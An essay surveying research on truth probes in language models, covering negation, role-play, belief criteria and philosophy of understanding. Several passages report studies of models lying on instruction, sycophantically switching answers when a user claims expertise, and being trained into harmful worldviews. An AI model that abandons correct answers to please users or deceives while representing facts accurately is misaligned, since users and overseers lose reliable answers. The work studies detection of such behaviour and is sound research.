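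The results were much worse when the training sentences all said "larger than" and the test sentences all said "smaller than". The wording classifier scored 0%, the probe on the 13-billion model 7% and the probe on the 70-billion model 55%. Guessing would give about 50%. The classifier presumably scored 0% because it had learned that a sentence is true if the bigger number comes first, which is backwards for "smaller than". The probe on the 13-billion model seems to have learned much the same rule.

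### Negation, counting and other languages

Poulis and colleagues found that the word "not" causes similar trouble in some layers but not in others. They used a measure called AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and scoring every false sentence above every true one gives 0. In some early layers of the 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on sentences like the one about Paris was almost perfect on new sentences of the same kind, but scored about 0 on ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In the middle layers, such a probe did well on both kinds.

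The early layers seem to register whether a city and a country belong together, and the model seems to process the "not" only later. After that, the score varies with truth, even though "not" has reversed the relation between truth and the rest of the words. This is the closest thing to a constancy in these experiments.

The result held only for fairly simple sentences. The probe also worked when a sentence joined two facts with "and", but not for sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Even a probe trained on sentences with two-city lists scored only 0.57 on the five-city lists. In arithmetic, probes worked for single sums, but one trained on calculations with two operations scored below 0.65 on calculations with three.

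Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are less universal than earlier work suggested. A simpler explanation for some of the failures is that the model hadn't worked out the answer by the time it reached the full stop, so there was no signal to find. They reply that a probe trained on the five-city sentences themselves scored 0.82, so the activations do carry the information. But with a score of 0.82, the model could still have got many of the sentences wrong, and nobody compared the probe with the model's own answers. The four models they tested were also small, with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

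The prompt also affects these results. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before each sentence, the direction for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the earlier one. A probe trained on single sums then sorted the simple sentences about cities perfectly, whereas it scored 0.96 without the question. Perhaps the question leads the model to prepare a "yes" or "no", and the probe partly detects that upcoming answer.

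There is less evidence about other languages. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) derives a direction for negation from English sentences and applies it to Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian. Adding the direction to a model's activations introduced a negation at least 85.6% of the time, and subtracting it removed one at least 88% of the time. A model that negates sentences the same way in every language has part of what a shared truth signal would need. But models answer some factual questions differently in different languages, so researchers would have to fit a truth direction in English and test it on those questions.

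### When the model plays a part

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on each of five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe worked well on the other four. All five did badly, scoring roughly 0.55, on two kinds of material that involve some pretence.

In one of these, a prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Ying and colleagues count a *true* statement as the lie here, because the user expects false ones. A probe that still tracked literal truth would get nearly all these labels backwards and score close to 0. A score of 0.55 suggests that the pretence muddled the signal.

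Ying and colleagues call the other kind sycophantic lying. A model answers a science question, then is asked it again by a user who claims expertise and backs a different answer. If the model switches, they count the new answer as a lie. That label is doubtful, because someone who changes her mind when an expert disagrees isn't lying. Shapira and colleagues also found that models treat users' opinions much as they treat what other people say. If the model's internal representation of what is true changed along with its answer, a truth probe that finds no lie is working correctly. A probe trained on the switches detected them almost perfectly, but it may have learned only to recognize a change of answer.

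*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracks a truth direction through whole conversations, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. The researchers fitted the direction to questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and read the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". When a user announced that it was "opposite day", false answers began to score as true. The researchers then included opposite-day examples when fitting the direction, so that it would still separate true answers from false ones after such an announcement.

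The improved direction still reversed in longer conversations. In one script, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. By the end, false answers to questions about chakras scored higher than true ones, while the scores for general science hardly changed. In another script, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, and the scores swung depending on which copy was speaking. A science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun had very little effect. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representations adapt to the role the model is playing, rather than reflecting a change in anything like belief.

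In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) seem to find the opposite. They had models play 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin, and scored false claims the characters would have believed, such as that the aether transmits light. A score of 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. A prompt alone made Llama 3.3 70B identify itself as the character every time, but barely raised the claims' scores. More intensive training raised them more. The researchers also tested the model's behaviour, either by presenting a claim as something the model had said and replying "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", or by asking a question whose answer depended on the claim.

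| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift towards "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| On answers given in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| On a character's voice and worldview | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Producing broadly harmful behaviour | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The bottom row covers different claims. Its shift was measured on falsehoods about historical evils, such as denials that atrocities happened, while the behavioural figures cover a wider range of statements.

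The two studies may be compatible. The chakra conversation contained many statements about the subject of the test questions, all made by the model, whereas a prompt that says who Darwin was needn't mention the aether. A model might keep its verdicts when it takes on a name and a manner, but change them on a topic where it has already taken a different position in the conversation. An experimenter could test this by having the model, as Darwin, defend the aether for ten turns before scoring the claim.

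### Is it a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for calling an internal state belief-like, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree. They look inside the model because the usual ways of finding out what someone believes don't work on it. For example, economists can pay people for correct forecasts, but this incentive doesn't work on a model because it can't spend money.

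Their criterion of **accuracy** requires that the state usually be right about things we would expect the model to get right. Probes do well by this criterion on geography and single sums.

**Coherence** concerns how the verdicts fit together. A state that scores "Paris is in France" as true should score its negation as false, and rewording the sentence shouldn't change the score. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier found that one probe's accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% on negated sentences. The newer probes do better in the middle layers, but the trouble with "larger" and "smaller" is also a failure of coherence.

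Under the criterion of **uniformity**, the same state should work for every subject. The transfer between five kinds of truth supports this. Ying and colleagues also found a single direction that worked for everything when they trained on all their material together, including the lies, though they suggest it may only be a mixture of narrower ones. Herrmann and Levinstein don't insist on a single direction, because they want uniformity mainly so that we can read a model's beliefs on subjects where we don't know the answers. A direction that reverses during a conversation is a serious problem for that purpose.

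**Use** requires the model to rely on the state when it produces text. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for the rain. If researchers push its state for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and it then recommends a newspaper, it was probably using that state. Ying and colleagues tried something similar on a smaller model with 1,024 factual questions. Pushing the state along most subject-specific directions raised the odds of the correct answer over a wrong one, by about 5% on average, but pushing it along the general direction lowered them by about 7%. Lampinen and colleagues found that the same push could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

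The evidence on use is the weakest of the four. The role-play table supports this assessment, because the model with a trained worldview stood by its claims slightly more often than the harmful model, although its truth signal had moved less than half as far. Something other than this signal must also affect whether a model defends a claim. Overall, models seem to have belief-like states about simple facts, but probably not one general state that guides everything they output.

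### What is so and what people say

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a probe had found truth. Researchers have to train and test probes on settled facts, and Herrmann and Levinstein point out that other properties coincide with truth on those facts, such as being "true and believed by most Westerners" or being true and easy to check online. Requiring coherence doesn't exclude these properties, because what most people believe is also fairly coherent.

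We can rule out the simplest alternative, that the signal measures how often people write a sentence, because hardly anyone writes that Paris is not in Australia. But that sentence follows from things people say constantly, so the signal could still measure agreement with what is commonly accepted.

Two results are reasons to take that possibility seriously. One is that probes transfer between empirical facts and fiction. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" scores as true, although neither Frodo nor the ring existed. The model may represent the sentence as a claim about the book, which would make it true, but the probe could also be detecting whatever counts as the right thing to say on a subject.

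The other comes from the old falsehoods that Sturgeon and colleagues used. Training on answers in character raised these by only 0.05, to 0.43 on the scale from false to true, so they must have started at about 0.38, well above the average false statement. Perhaps the model still reflects what people once wrote about the aether, but these claims may just be harder to recognize as false than the ones that set the scale. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probes may track something like coherence or the likelihood of a statement.

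*Social Priors* (2026) describes a more direct test. The researchers fitted a truth direction to the model Qwen3-32B, using cities and Spanish vocabulary, and kept it fixed. They then trained copies of the model, each on texts describing one of four rival versions of the world. The direction still separated ordinary true and false sentences well in every copy, but the scores for claims about the four worlds depended on what a copy's texts said. In all 12 cases the researchers could test, negating these claims lowered the scores for the world the copy had learned about and raised them for the three it had not.

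But a person who had read only those texts would believe them too. If every notice in a county lists the bridge as closed, drivers there will think it is closed, and their belief is about the bridge even if the notices are wrong. To test whether a model tracks the facts or only what people say, an experiment has to give it evidence that the majority is mistaken.

Researchers could invent a county with 200 bridges, so that the pretraining text contains nothing about it, and train a model on two kinds of report. Residents post often and mostly copy one another, while the road crew reports each bridge once. For 150 of the bridges, the texts also describe lorries crossing or turning back, and these descriptions always agree with the crew's reports. For the other 50, the texts contain only residents' posts that the bridge is closed and the crew's report that it is open. A signal in the model that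 tracks what is commonly said would score "closed" as true, whereas one that reflects the weight of evidence about the bridge would score "open" higher. The second signal should still score "Most residents say that the bridge is closed" as true.

A second model should learn from texts in which the residents are right about the 150 bridges, to check that the first didn't just favour official reports. A model that passed would still depend on written evidence, but so would most people judging a bridge they can't see.

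### How training could make a mistake possible

Suppose researchers find an activation that usually occurs when a bridge is closed. That correlation alone doesn't make it a representation of closed bridges, because a representation can be mistaken. If the activation sometimes occurs when a bridge is open, the correlation is weaker, but that doesn't amount to a mistake.

One way to explain the difference is by function. Hearts exist because pumping blood helped their owners survive, so pumping is their function, and a heart that doesn't pump is failing to perform it. Similarly, if some process kept an internal state *because* it correlated with closed bridges, the state's function is to track closed bridges. If the state occurs when the bridge is open, it is in error.

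Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière apply this idea to language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They argue that post-training can do the selecting when it favours factually correct answers. Suppose an official has checked some bridges and written an answer key. Training rewards the model for answering "closed" when that matches the key, and strengthens whatever states led to the answer. States that correlated with the condition of the bridges led to rewards more often than states that correlated with, say, the length of the question, so training kept them because of that correlation with the bridges' condition.

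They add that pretraining alone may do this in some limited domains, where a state that tracks the world helps a model predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein argue more generally that we can't infer from a model's training goal that it doesn't track truth. Evolution selects for having descendants, yet people track the truth about many things as a means to that end.

The reward depends directly on the key and only indirectly on the bridge, so it is hard to tell which of the two the model's internal state tracks. Philosophers discuss the same problem using frogs, which snap at any small dark thing that moves. It is hard to say whether the frog's internal state has the function of tracking flies or small dark things, since both explain how its ancestors got fed. For the model, it seems reasonable to look at how the key was made. If officials checked the bridges and would correct a wrong entry,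 then the condition of the bridges helped explain the model's rewards, and an outdated entry is a failure of that checking process. If raters just liked the sound of "closed", the bridges played no part in the rewards. Two models could therefore have identical activations even though only one of the models can be wrong about a bridge, and no probe could tell them apart.

Burge doesn't think that function explains representation, because natural selection rewards survival, which isn't the same as accuracy. A bird that takes off at every shadow may live longer than one that correctly identifies hawks but is sometimes slow. His objection is weaker against training with a carefully checked answer key, which rewards answers for being correct, than against training on what raters enjoy.

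Most chat models have had both kinds of training, and there is some evidence that post-training changes how they represent truth. Ying and colleagues compared Llama models before and after post-training. In the 70-billion-parameter model, probes trained on ordinary truths detected the sycophantic answers with a score of 0.74 before post-training and 0.62 after. If those answers are lies, post-training has made the model's signal for truth less uniform.

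### What more would understanding take?

Someone might accept that a model has a state that tracks closed bridges, and that this state can be wrong about them, but still deny that the model understands "The bridge is closed". Philosophers disagree about what else understanding requires, and the evidence from probes and behaviour bears on some of their answers much more than others.

Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs if we can usefully explain and predict its behaviour by attributing them to it. Briscoe stresses that Dennett took the patterns in such behaviour to be real, whether or not anyone notices them. Sturgeon and colleagues use the word "belief" in roughly this sense. On this view, the behavioural results are direct evidence about whether models have beliefs, and they are mixed. Models trained on answers given in character stood by their characters' false beliefs only 14.2%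 of the time, on average across the 15 characters, so we predict them better by treating them as actors than as believers. By the same test, models have many ordinary beliefs about cities and sums. To predict what a model will say in a long conversation like the one about chakras, we also have to take account of the role it is playing.

An inferentialist such as Brandom thinks that understanding a claim means knowing what follows from it, what supports it and what it rules out. On this view, a truth direction matters only if it affects what the model infers. The tests in which models had to reason from a claim are therefore more relevant than the probes, and models did this quite often after enough training. This evidence supports part of what Brandom means by understanding. But he also requires a speaker to be answerable for her commitments, and researchers can't find that in a model's activations.

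John Haugeland thought the trouble with artificial intelligence is that "computers don't give a damn", a remark Almotahari quotes with approval. In his later work, he explained that people who understand a subject hold themselves to getting it right. A surveyor who gets two different lengths for the same bridge can't just write down both. She measures again, checks her instruments and, if the lengths still differ, begins to doubt her method.

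Truth probes can't show that a model cares in this way. As Herrmann and Levinstein note, true beliefs are as useful to a deceiver as to an honest speaker, so a model could represent the facts accurately and not care whether its outputs fit them. Behaviour is slightly better evidence. Qwen3-32B gave sums that contradicted its own recorded steps, which the surveyor couldn't do. Newer models may go back and check, but training can reward checking, and a system might then check without caring what it finds. Haugeland would want to know whether anything is at stake for the system, and none of these experiments measured that.

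John Searle argued in 1980 that manipulating symbols by their shapes can't amount to understanding. He imagined himself in a room, following an English rulebook that tells him which Chinese characters to pass out in reply to those that come in. People outside take the replies for those of a Chinese speaker, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle also thought that brains have causal powers that a program lacks.

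We can add a truth probe to Searle's story. Suppose the rulebook tells him to pencil a dot on certain slips, and 97% of the dotted slips contain true sentences. He uses the dots to choose his replies, so they meet the criterion of use. Anyone who worked out the system could read the dots as researchers read activations, but Searle still wouldn't know that one of the slips is about a bridge.

Searle's critics answered that the man is only one part of the system, and that the man, the rulebook and the slips might *together* understand Chinese. Searle replied that he could memorize the rulebook and work outdoors, so that he was the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. The critics think he would then have a second system running inside him, which understands Chinese although he doesn't. More accurate probes wouldn't settle this dispute, because both sides already accept that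 the dots correlate with the truth.
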